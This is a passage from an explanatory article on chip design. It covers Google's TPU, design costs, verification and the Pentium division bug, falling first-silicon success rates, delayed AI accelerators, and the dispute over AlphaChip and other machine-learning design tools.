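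On average, the TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel processor and the Nvidia graphics processor in Google's data centres at the time, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The comparison probably overstates the TPU's advantage, since the people who designed it also ran the tests, and mostly used slower floating-point arithmetic on the Intel processor. They estimated that using eight-bit arithmetic throughout would have reduced the TPU's advantage over that processor in work per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, which is still a very large gain for a chip that took so little time to design.

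But the short schedule did hold back the first TPU, by limiting its connection to memory rather than its grid of multipliers. Four of the six networks spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. The engineers calculated that the faster type of memory on the Nvidia card would have tripled the TPU's performance for about 10% more chip area, but they had no time to design the connection to it. They also left out energy-saving features and support for skipping multiplications by zero.

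### One core compared with a Pentium

Lattin's regularization factor, the number of devices on a chip divided by the number drawn individually, roughly measures how much design work copying saves. Software now draws nearly all transistors, so in a modern version "drawn" has to mean designed once, by whatever method. For a chip made only of identical cores, the factor equals the number of cores, and the team has to design only the transistors in one core.

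The table below shows the result of this division for four chips. The figures for three of them come from *Epiphany-V* (Olofsson, 2016). The fourth is the WSE-2 of 2021, the second wafer-sized chip from the American company Cerebras. The last column compares one core of each chip with Intel's original Pentium of 1993, which had 3.1 million transistors.

| Chip | Transistors | Cores | Transistors per core | Pentiums per core |
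|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Broadwell (general-purpose) | 7.2 billion | 24 | 300 million | 97 |
| Nvidia P100 (graphics and AI) | 15.3 billion | 56 | 273 million | 88 |
| Epiphany-V (general-purpose) | 4.56 billion | 1,024 | 4.5 million | 1.4 |
| Cerebras WSE-2 (AI) | 2.6 trillion | 850,000 | 3.1 million | 1 |

By this measure, the graphics processor is hardly more repetitive than Intel's general-purpose one. But each of its 56 cores contains 64 identical arithmetic units, for a total of 3,584. If those units count as the repeated part, the chip has 4.3 million transistors per unit, 1.4 times as many as in a Pentium. The result therefore depends heavily on what one calls a core.

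The WSE-2 is the extreme case. Most manufacturers cut a silicon wafer into dozens or hundreds of chips, but Cerebras leaves almost the whole wafer in one piece, about 22 centimetres square. It has more than 800,000 times as many transistors as the Pentium, yet each of its cores has only about as many as one Pentium. Each core has 48 kilobytes of memory, which at six transistors per bit takes 2.4 million transistors and leaves about 700,000 for logic. The Pentium had only 16 kilobytes of cache, which left about 2.3 million. A team that could design a Pentium in 1993 would have had less logic to design in one of these cores, although connecting the cores and supplying the wafer with power and cooling are much harder problems.

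Cerebras's first wafer-sized chip, from 2019, had 1.2 trillion transistors and 400,000 cores, or 3 million transistors per core. Two years later Cerebras had more than doubled the number of transistors, but the number per core stayed almost exactly the same, because nearly all the extra transistors went into more copies of the core.

Repetition also makes it possible to manufacture such a large chip. If a wafer has one defect in every ten square centimetres, a chip of this size has about 46 defects. A single elaborate processor that size would almost never work, but a grid of 850,000 cores can lose 46 and send data around them. Smaller chips benefit in the same way. Berkeley Lab's slides mention a Cisco network processor with 188 working cores and four spares.

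Repeating a core saves less design work than the number of cores suggests, because every chip has parts that occur only once. Suppose 1,024 identical cores fill 99% of a chip and the remaining 1% is unique. The team then has to design one core, about 0.1% of the chip, plus the unique 1%. The regularization factor is about 91, not 1,024, and more than nine-tenths of the design work goes into the unique 1%. As long as that share stays the same, adding more cores hardly raises the factor.

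### What such a chip costs to design

The most widely repeated figure for the cost of chip design comes from the consultancy International Business Strategies, which estimated in 2018 that designing a 5-nanometre chip would cost about $540 million. The total includes architecture, verification, physical design, software and prototypes, among other work. It is a projection for a typical large design, and outsiders cannot check it against real budgets because the firm does not name the projects behind it in its public charts.

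Some companies may well spend $540 million to develop a chip, though. Andreas Olofsson, founder of the small chip company Adapteva, puts the cost of 100 American engineers at a little over $50,000 a day, or about $125,000 per engineer for a year of 250 working days. At that rate, $540 million pays for about 4,300 engineer-years, and the roadmap of 2001 reported thousands of engineer-years for a leading processor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Steep Spike For Chip Complexity And Unknowns* also says that a single advanced chip *can* cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But these figures are for some of the industry's most ambitious products, so they do not show what a company must spend to use a new manufacturing process.

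Epiphany-V, Olofsson's own chip, is the best-known counterexample. It has 1,024 general-purpose cores on 117 square millimetres of silicon and was made with a 16-nanometre process, for which the same consultancy's estimate is about $106 million. Olofsson lists 5,112 hours of design work, about two and a half person-years. He did 4,100 of those hours himself in less than a year, or about 80 hours a week, and one colleague and three contractors did the rest. At Lattin's 1979 rate, the project would have taken more than five million person-years.

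Olofsson built as much of the chip as possible by repeating one rectangular tile. Each tile contains a core, its memory and its part of the network, and its wires meet those of the neighboring tile at their shared edge, so software could assemble the chip without drawing any wires between tiles. Other ways of assembling it failed because the chip's design did not fit in the memory of the project's only server, a machine from 2010. Going from RTL to finished layout took 18 to 30 hours, so Olofsson could change the design and rerun everything within about a day.

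Olofsson claims that the chip cost a hundredth of the usual amount. He gives no total budget, but at his own rate the 5,112 hours come to about $320,000, before masks, software licences and bought-in blocks. He puts the usual cost at $20 million to $1 billion, so the claim could mean anything from $200,000 to $10 million. It seems believable for the design work, but there are reasons to doubt that a competitive product would cost so little. Olofsson wrote the paper before the chips came back from the factory, so it contains no measured speed or power. Epiphany-V was the fifth generation of an architecture he began in 2008, and much of its programming software already existed. Assuming six transistors per bit, memory accounts for 71% of its transistors. Its area breakdown shows no controller for external memory, the part that Google's team had no time to improve.

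Lack of money seems to have limited Adapteva more than design did. In 2011 the company finished an unusually energy-efficient 64-core chip but never produced it in volume for lack of funds. Around the same time, it completed the layout of a 1,024-core chip but could not afford to have it made.

### Memory, packaging, networks and compilers

A sceptic can reply that the difficult work has only moved from designing each core to connecting many simple ones, supplying them with data and deciding what each one does. Borkar anticipated part of this problem in 2007, when he estimated that the network between the cores of a future chip could use about 150 watts alone, and that an ordinary connection to memory would use 25 watts to carry 100 gigabytes a second. He suggested stacking memory directly on the processor to shorten the wires.

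Google's seventh-generation TPU can do 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 100 times as many as the first TPU could at 16 bits. Its memory connection is about 217 times as fast, at 7,370 gigabytes a second compared with 34. The faster connection comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in the same package. The processor now consists of chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that work together as one chip.

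A package like this is harder to design than a single chip. An engineer at the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that the number of connections between pieces of silicon had quickly reached about 10 million, and that he expected 50 million within two to three years. Most of these connections are as repetitive as the cores. Olofsson found that the symmetry of Epiphany-V made it trivial to plan its 3,460 external contacts. Heat is less regular. A cell in the middle of a package gets hotter than an identical one at the edge, and the heat slows its transistors. The Synopsys engineer described chips that came back from the factory with timing faults because the designers' models had not properly accounted for heat or power.

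Google connects up to 9,216 of these TPUs in one system. If each chip has six neighbours, the system has 27,648 links of a few standard kinds. Copying the links takes little design work, but each copy can also fail. If each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, the whole system has only a 40% chance of getting through a day without a chip failure. Engineers therefore have to design ways to detect faults, replace chips and resume the work.

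Compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions for the chip, have taken over much of what control logic used to do. Intel and Hewlett-Packard's Itanium processor relied on the compiler to find independent instructions. Hennessy and Patterson recall that this worked well for highly structured numerical programs but not for ordinary ones with unpredictable branches, and that the computer scientist Donald Knuth later judged the necessary compilers "basically impossible to write". Neural networks are highly structured, which is probably why the approach succeeded with the TPU. Even so, Google's engineers chose the size of the TPU's main on-chip memory partly to simplify the compiler, because they had so little time.

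The objection is right about where the work is now. In the consultancy's later estimate for a 2-nanometre chip, software alone makes up over 40% of the cost. But most of this work does not grow in step with the number of transistors, because a company designs one package, one kind of link and one compiler and uses them for every copy of the chip. The number of ways in which hardware, software, heat and power can affect each other does grow. These interactions can cause faults that are hard to find before manufacture, which is one reason some AI chips have been late.

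## 1994 to 2026: checking a design before it is made

In the summer of 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of prime numbers on several computers. The one with Intel's new Pentium processor gave slightly different results from the others, and by October he had traced the difference to the processor's division circuit. The correct answer to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 begins 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel had already found the fault in its own tests, but only after it had started selling the chip.

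### The Pentium's missing table entries

The Pentium computed a quotient one base-4 digit at a time. At each step it looked up the next digit, a whole number from −2 to 2, in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder. Those bits do not always determine the best digit, but later steps can correct a slightly wrong choice as long as the remainder stays within certain bounds. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. A division that used one of them got too small a digit, which left a remainder too large for later steps to correct.

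Intel blamed a script that had copied the table into the hardware. Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope three decades later and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which were harmless. He suspected a mistake in the mathematics behind the table. The table was stored in a programmable logic array, one of the regular structures that Lattin had recommended in 1979. These structures are easy to draw, but engineers still have to check that they contain the right transistors.

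Intel estimated that one in nine billion random pairs of numbers would trigger the fault. A simulation doing 1,000 divisions a second would need 104 days on average to find such a pair. A finished Pentium, which took about 40 cycles of its 66 MHz clock per division, would need about an hour and a half.

At first Intel replaced the chip only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. In December, after IBM stopped shipping computers with the Pentium, Intel offered everyone a free replacement and took a charge of $475 million. The repair was small, and corrected Pentiums sold well for years.

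### More states than anyone can test

Suppose a small block stores two 32-bit numbers. Its 64 bits of storage have 2⁶⁴ possible states, or about 18 billion billion. A simulator that checked a million states a second would need about 585,000 years to check them all, and a thousand such simulators would need about 585 years. Even then, the test would be incomplete, because what the block does next also depends on its inputs. Adding one more bit of storage takes almost no design work but doubles the number of states.

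In *I created the Verification Gap*, Narayan and Symons, two engineers from Oracle's research laboratory, define the verification gap as the difference between what engineers can design and what they can verify. They suggest several ways to measure it, which give conflicting results. The growing number of verification engineers per designer pointed to a widening gap, but the number of respins did not.

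Companies limited respins partly by hiring. According to SemiWiki, the number of design engineers in the Wilson Research Group's surveys rose by 50% between 2014 and 2022 and the number of verification engineers by 144%, until projects had as many verification engineers as design engineers. The design engineers also spent about half their time on verification. If both groups worked the same hours, about three-quarters of their combined time went into verification.

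Some of this work is avoidable. Narayan and Symons interviewed what they admit was an unscientific sample of designers, verification engineers and managers. The interviewees complained of designers who made a circuit more complicated to save a few gates, and of specifications that were late, incomplete or still changing. They thought that some verification engineers were two to ten times as productive as others with equal experience, yet few companies had tried to find out why. Debugging also makes the work hard to plan. In a 2024 survey cited in Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, it took up 47% of verification engineers' time, and the amount varies widely between projects.

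### Simulation, emulation and prototypes

Since engineers cannot test every state, they choose situations that seem likely to reveal faults, add random ones, and record which parts of the design the tests have exercised. Most of this testing happens in simulation, where a program calculates the signals in the design for each tick of the clock. Simulation lets engineers inspect any signal, but it is slow.

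Emulators are faster. They are large machines whose hardware engineers can configure to reproduce the logic of a new design, so many parts of the design operate at the same time, as they would on the chip. Engineers can also build a prototype from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic can be changed after manufacture. Prototypes usually run faster than emulators but make it harder to see what went wrong.

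Siemens (2026), which sells all three kinds of tool, puts the practical limit of simulation and emulation at millions of clock cycles, or at best a few billion. It reports that Nvidia ran tens of trillions of cycles on an FPGA prototype within a few days. A chip with a 2 GHz clock runs a few billion cycles in a second or two and ten trillion in 83 minutes, so Nvidia's run was equivalent to only a few hours of one chip's operation at that speed. Even if each of ten trillion cycles reached a new state of the 64-bit block, they would cover only about one in 1.8 million of its states.

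These machines are useful mainly because they can run real software before the chip exists. They can expose faults that appear only when firmware, processors and memory work together, but they cannot prove that no faults remain.

### From two circuits to one logic puzzle

After the Pentium fault, chip companies turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover all inputs at once. In 1995 J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved with a computer's help that the division program of AMD's forthcoming K5 processor was correct. In 2009 Intel's engineers reported that they had relied mainly on formal proof to check the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out instructions, and had dropped the usual simulation tests for it. The work took about 20 person-years.

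A more routine use is equivalence checking, which establishes that two versions of a circuit do the same thing. Synthesis tools constantly rearrange logic, and engineers need to know that the gates still match the RTL. Suppose the RTL specifies

a AND (b OR c)

and the synthesis tool builds

(a AND b) OR (a AND c).

The checker feeds the same inputs to both versions and connects their outputs to an extra gate that gives 1 only when they differ. If no input can produce a 1, the versions are equivalent. A program can try all eight combinations of three one-bit inputs, but two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ combinations, which is too many to try, so the checker needs a better method.

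The checker therefore turns the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output g gives three conditions:

- g is false, or a is true.
- g is false, or b is true.
- g is true, or a is false, or b is false.

The other gates have similar lists, and a final condition requires the outputs of the two versions to differ. If no set of values meets all the conditions, the program has proved that the versions are equivalent. If the tool had wrongly built (a AND b) OR c, the solver could return a = 0 and c = 1, for which the RTL gives 0 and the gates give 1. Engineers can use this example to find the mistake.

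Equivalence checking avoids much of the explosion in states. When both versions of a design store the same bits, the checker can pair up their storage elements and compare only the logic between them, without following the chip through long sequences of events. Checking whether the RTL does what people want is harder, because a fault may take thousands of cycles to appear and there may be no second version to compare the RTL with.

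Modern SAT solvers guess some values, work out what follows from them and learn from contradictions. If a solver finds that x = 1 and y = 0 cannot both hold, it adds this as a new condition, which rules out a quarter of all combinations. Solvers can often handle formulas with millions of variables that come from real circuits. Singh, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, suggest that this is because a solver can work through such a formula in chunks and carry only a short summary from one chunk to the next. In an adder, for example, each bit position passes little more than a carry to its neighbour. But some practical problems still take solvers exponential time, according to lecture notes from MIT.

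### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The conditions for ordinary two-input gates have at most three parts each, so equivalence checking is a case of 3-SAT, the problem at the centre of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, the hardest formulas with n variables take at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed number above zero. AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described OpenAI's machine-checked proof and the simpler ones that soon followed. Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The o(n) in the title means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as formulas get larger.

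This does not make chip verification easier for now. Interia GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* cites an analysis in which the new method becomes faster than naive search only at about 10 million variables. Naive search at that size takes 2^10,000,000 steps, a number with about three million digits, and the new method is just as slow there, so neither is practical. Solvers already handle some circuit formulas of this size by exploiting the circuit's structure, which a method designed for the worst case does not need.

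In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis, expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people", though he thinks later improvements might matter. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, thinks computing could become much more efficient in many areas. But the new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that P versus NP remains open.

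### First-silicon success from 2020 to 2026

Surveys by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group are the best available record of how well these methods work together. For about 20 years, roughly 30% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success. Siemens' *Part 12* (2021) found that the number of respins did not increase between 2012 and 2020, although designs had become more complex. After that, the results got much worse.

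| Year | Participants | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,492 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 980 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 597 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 604 | 5% | most |

Not all of these participants worked on chips with a fixed design. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* counts FPGA engineers, who can correct a fault without a new manufacturing run, among the 980 participants in 2022. In 2026, according to Siemens EDA, 320 participants worked on fixed chips and 284 on FPGAs, so the 5% represents about 16 people. If the 320 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, too small to explain a fall from 14%. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gives a margin of 3 points for the whole sample that year.

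A bigger problem is that the participants changed. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 the organizers recruited people from industry lists, including the members of Siemens' own training site. From 2024 they used a company that supplies survey participants, and screened them for relevant experience. This seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems. Siemens therefore advises caution when comparing results from before and after the change. Of the falls from 32% to 24%, from 24% to 14% and from 14% to 5%, only the second spans the change.

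However, Siemens has given two accounts of the 2024 survey. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from "multiple acquired industry lists", much like the samples in earlier surveys. If that is correct, the break came between 2024 and 2026, and the drop from 14% to 5% is the doubtful comparison.

The mix of projects also matters, because processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators were particularly common in the 2026 sample. Sigasi quotes 84% as the share of chip projects with an embedded processor in 2024, and Siemens reports 97% for 2026. Chips probably did not change that much in two years, so some of the increase may come from a change in who participated. But to explain the whole decline to 5%, accelerators would have to make up 65% of the 2026 sample, even if there had been none in 2024, none of them ever worked the first time, and other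 projects still succeeded 14.4% of the time.

First-silicon success has probably fallen since 2020, given that it also fell between the two surveys before the change. The size of the fall is much less certain.

### What causes respins

Logic faults remain the most common cause of respins, but 41% of respins in 2020 involved analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as radio waves or sensor readings. Safety features contributed to 11% and security features to 10%. A respin can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. SemiWiki ranks the causes in 2022 as logic, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

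Many of these faults have little to do with having billions of transistors. Processes at 7 nanometres or below accounted for only about 16% of the analog cases in 2020. Siemens' *Part 12* for 2022 found analog respins in nearly half of designs with fewer than a million gates, which were often chips for sensors or cars.

Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that by 2024 the share of respins caused by logic faults was stable or falling, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were becoming more common. Yield problems can come from the factory, the design or a poor match between the two, so these categories do not cleanly separate design from manufacturing.

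Foster, who leads the Siemens EDA study, refuses to name a single cause for the decline and rejects simple explanations such as larger designs, too few engineers or tight schedules. He has offered several partial explanations, however. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, he points to carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that have started to design their own chips but lack the experience of older chip companies and often underestimate verification. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, he calls the situation "Productivity Gap 2.0", although he argued in 2013 that the industry never felt the first gap.

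Matt Graham of Cadence, a design-software company, gives a different reason in the same article. He says companies that used to design one chip every 18 months now design four or five a year, without hiring enough people to match. If he is right, companies can produce more working chips even with a lower success rate. A company that finishes four chips a year with one respin each produces far more new designs than one that gets a single chip right every 18 months.

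Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* blames haste caused by the AI boom, which affects even companies that do not make advanced chips. Brian Bailey, who wrote it, concedes in the comments that the survey does not establish a cause, and that companies may also have been cutting costs. AI tools may eventually relieve the pressure, but in 2026 only 9% of participants used them throughout verification.

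### What a respin costs

A 3-nanometre mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Foster, and another manufacturing run takes months. Before that run, engineers must find the fault, correct the design and check it again. If they can fix the fault by changing only the wiring, they can keep the transistor masks and sometimes use half-finished wafers the factory has set aside. If they have to change the transistors, they must start from bare silicon.

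For a successful product, the delay usually costs more than the masks. Suppose a $30 million respin causes a three-month delay to a chip that would bring in $5 billion a quarter. The postponed sales are worth about 167 times the cost of the respin. Competitors may also release a better chip in the meantime, and Foster warns that a single respin can wipe out a whole product cycle.

A chip that needs a respin can still do well. Siemens' *Part 2* notes that most successful designs have gone into production on their second version. The first chips let engineers run tests at full speed, so they can find in hours what would take years to find in simulation. An executive at Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Some companies that design chips for their own use also budget for respins. First-silicon success therefore also depends on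 how much risk a company accepts, so a low success rate does not by itself mean that the designs were too difficult for the engineers.

### AI chips that were late

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators had a design fault that functional verification would not have caught, because the logic was correct and the problem was in how the physical design behaved in production. In August 2024, five months after announcing the chips, Nvidia said it had changed a mask to improve the yield, without needing to change the chip's functions. The press reported at the time that the delay would be three months or more. In October, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low. He called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault" rather than that of TSMC, which manufactured the chip. Nvidia still sold about $11 billion worth of Blackwell products in the quarter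 that ended in January 2025.

Microsoft's delay had more to do with management. In June 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that mass production of the company's next Maia accelerator would slip by at least six months, into 2026. It attributed the delay to unplanned design changes, too few staff and high turnover. Some of the changes, which OpenAI had requested, reportedly made the chip unstable in simulation. Simulation apparently exposed the problem before manufacture, but the team then needed more time to correct it. Microsoft introduced the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026.

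Reuters reported that Meta cancelled an earlier chip, an accelerator for running trained networks, after a disappointing small-scale trial, and in 2022 ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's graphics processors instead. Meta lost time and money on the design, but it could still buy working chips from Nvidia.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a more ambiguous case from 2026. OpenAI may have made the second version to improve efficiency, correct faults, or both. If volume production begins with the second version, Jalapeño would not count as a first-silicon success under the survey's definition, even if the first chips worked.

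## 2020 to 2025: learning systems that place and optimize circuits

The first machine-learning systems to contribute to commercial chips searched for circuit designs that were faster, smaller or used less power. Engineers still decided what the chip should do, and gave the systems a specification or a working circuit to start from. The best known of these systems is AlphaChip, which Google introduced in 2020 and has used on several generations of its TPU accelerators.

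### How AlphaChip lays out a block

Designers divide a TPU into dozens of blocks. Each block has millions of standard cells and up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories. Software had placed standard cells since the 1980s, but engineers still placed macros by hand. According to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), they waited up to 72 hours for EDA software to evaluate each placement and then tried again, often for months.

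AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. It works like this:

1. Ordinary software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30.
2. A neural network receives the sizes and connections of all macros and clusters, the positions of the macros already on the grid, and the next macro to place. The largest macros come first.
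3. The network gives every square a probability. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too crowded, then picks one of the rest according to the probabilities.
4. When all the macros are on the grid, a simpler program places the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and pushes overlapping components apart.
5. The program scores the finished placement, adjusts the network and starts again with an empty grid.

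Only the finished placement earns a score:

score = −(wire length) − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The program estimates a wire's length by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the components the wire connects. If a wire connects components at (2, 3), (5, 7) and (6, 4), the rectangle is four squares wide and four high, so the estimate is eight. Congestion measures how full the wiring space is in the most crowded tenth of the squares, and density measures how tightly the components are packed.

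Engineers care more about speed and power than about this score. EDA software can calculate both, but it takes hours for each placement, and the network must learn from tens of thousands of placements. Running 10,000 evaluations one after another would take almost 14 years at 12 hours each, but 50 seconds at five milliseconds each.

The network can also be trained on other blocks beforehand, which is called pretraining. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), Google's team first trained part of the network to predict the scores of 10,000 placements, so that it would learn which features of a circuit matter. They then trained the whole system on up to 20 TPU blocks. Afterwards it could place an unfamiliar block in less than a second, and improve the result with a few hours of training on that block. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie,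 Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), three of the developers report that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pretraining took 48 hours to approach the results a pretrained one reached in six.

### The results of 2021

The 2021 *Nature* paper compares AlphaChip's placements of five TPU blocks with the ones Google's engineers made for the previous TPU. The delay in the table is how many picoseconds (trillionths of a second) late the slowest signal arrives, measured at a stage when later design steps can still correct small delays. Lower is better in every column.

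| Block | Delay: engineers | Delay: AlphaChip | Power: engineers | Power: AlphaChip | Wire: engineers | Wire: AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 ps | 84 ps | 3.74 W | 3.59 W | 51.12 m | 51.29 m |
| 2 | 75 ps | 59 ps | 3.56 W | 3.13 W | 62.92 m | 59.11 m |
| 3 | 18 ps | 11 ps | 1.42 W | 1.38 W | 20.74 m | 20.80 m |
| 4 | 58 ps | 52 ps | 2.17 W | 2.21 W | 29.16 m | 28.50 m |
| 5 | 107 ps | 68 ps | 3.23 W | 3.28 W | 37.99 m | 36.59 m |

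AlphaChip's placements had smaller delays than the engineers' on all five blocks, and lower power and shorter wires on three. They used 3.8% less power in total, but only about 1% less if block 2 is excluded. The engineers did better on three of the five blocks when the delays of all late signals were added up. Overall, AlphaChip's placements were roughly as good as the engineers' or slightly better. The larger gain was in time, since AlphaChip needed at most six hours per block after two days of pretraining.

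Google then used AlphaChip more widely. According to Goldie and colleagues, it laid out 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Google also adopted seven AlphaChip layouts for Axion, a general-purpose processor.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers in chip design soon questioned the results, partly because Google kept the TPU blocks secret and did not release all of its code. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that the *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip with weak versions of older methods, including simulated annealing, which TimberWolf had used on Intel's 386. In the 2020 tests, annealing took 18 hours to AlphaChip's six and still produced 14.4% longer wires and 24.1% more congestion. But Google's version of annealing could only swap, shift and mirror macros. A group that included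 Markov and several Google researchers added two more kinds of move and found that annealing then usually beat AlphaChip in less time. Google did not let the group publish, after an internal committee concluded that its experiments did not support its claims.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method on public designs. They published the first version in 2023 and a much larger one at the end of 2025. In the first version, both annealing and a commercial program from Cadence outperformed Google's code.

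They also found a step that the *Nature* paper had left out. When Google's software grouped the standard cells into clusters, it used starting positions that a commercial design program had calculated. Without useful starting positions, the wires in one test were up to 10% longer. The critics suspected that AlphaChip owed part of its success to the commercial program.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the network never receives these positions. In the critics' test, all the components started on top of each other in one corner, which produced useless clusters. When Google's team grouped the cells of a TPU block without starting positions, the wires were 0.8% shorter.

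They complained mainly that the critics had not tested AlphaChip as Google used it. The first replication skipped pretraining, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. It also used 26 programs instead of 512 to collect practice placements, and half as many graphics processors. In at least some cases it ended training too early, and its test chips used older manufacturing processes.

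Cheng and colleagues addressed most of this in the 2025 version. They started from the pretrained network Google released in 2024, used 256 programs to collect training data, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. They also improved the annealing program, which now runs 80 searches at once and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best eight.

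They tested three designs in three manufacturing processes. Annealing got the best score in six of the nine cases, even though AlphaChip had trained on that score. The pretrained AlphaChip got the best score in two, and a version without pretraining did in one. On finished layouts, annealing produced shorter wires than the pretrained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip had less total delay in six. Cadence's program produced the shortest wires in eight cases. It also used far less processor time. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing used 900, and Cadence's program used fewer than three.

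With the newer software, results were much the same with or without starting positions, which is evidence against the objection about them. Google was still wrong to leave the starting-position step out of the paper, because nobody could reproduce the method from the published description.

None of the main participants is neutral. Google's team is defending its own work, Kahng helped write one of the programs that the team claimed AlphaChip beat, and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Markov also alleged that the paper misreported its results, which the team denies. *Nature* investigated and in September 2024 published an addendum instead of a correction. The team regards this as a vindication, but Markov thinks the addendum left the main concerns unanswered.

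As of late 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study by outsiders that reproduced the *Nature* results. But the strongest evidence for AlphaChip comes from TPU blocks, on which nobody outside Google can test it. In a blind comparison on 20 blocks in 2020, Google's engineers preferred AlphaChip's placements to one commercial program's on 13 blocks, with four losses and three ties, and to another's on 15, with one loss and four ties. Software licences forbid Google to publish the details. The Decoder reports that Google advises companies to pretrain the system on their own blocks. The critics tried this with flipped and shifted versions of Ariane and got worse scores than with Google's general network. But these variants are a poor substitute for years of a company's own designs, so pretraining may work better inside Google.

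The public evidence shows that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough for commercial chips, but not that it outperforms well-tuned older methods. Markov suggests Google may use it mainly on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust it and would not accept worse layouts for the sake of a research paper.

### Adders, cells and software settings

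Nvidia applied reinforcement learning to smaller circuits. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers must compute which bit positions receive a carry from the position before. It can pass carries along one bit at a time, which is slow but uses few gates, or combine groups of bits in advance, which is faster but uses more gates. Nvidia's PrefixRL searches for good arrangements among the many between these extremes. According to *AI Reinvents Chip Design* in Communications of the ACM, Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors contain nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by AI. Even if each instance had 5,000 transistors, together they would make up less than 0.1% of the chip's 80 billion, and many are probably copies of the same few designs.

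Another Nvidia program, NVCell, draws the layouts of standard cells. It uses reinforcement learning to fix places where a layout breaks the factory's rules. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that this work used to take 8 to 10 people weeks or months, and that NVCell does it in one night on a single graphics processor. If the work took ten people three months, the program saves two and a half person-years each time Nvidia needs a new library of cells. Many chips can share one library, so the saving for each chip is smaller.

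Commercial tools such as Synopsys's DSO.ai tune the settings of the programs that do synthesis, placement and routing. Just 20 settings with three options each allow 3.5 billion combinations, so DSO.ai tries some of them and uses the results to decide what to try next. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that customers have used it on more than 100 chips that went to production. By Synopsys's own figures, DSO.ai can more than triple productivity and reduce power by up to 25%. The productivity gain applies only to engineers who run these programs. If they do a fifth of the work on a chip, tripling their productivity reduces the total work by about 13%.

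Google's AlphaEvolve can change the RTL itself. It uses a language model to propose changes to code, tests them and builds on the versions that score best. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that a TPU uses to multiply matrices. The TPU's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming chip. However, the synthesis software had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve probably did little to improve the finished chip. The result is still interesting because a language model made a correct change to RTL that experts had already optimized.

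### Why these tasks came first

People had already decided what each of these circuits should do, and software could score the results without asking an engineer.

| System | What people provide | What the system chooses | How software judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | a circuit and an area | positions of macros | wire length, congestion, density |
| PrefixRL | the sum to compute | arrangement of gates | area and delay |
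| NVCell | transistors and layout rules | layout of a cell | size and broken rules |
| DSO.ai | RTL and design software | software settings | speed, power and area |
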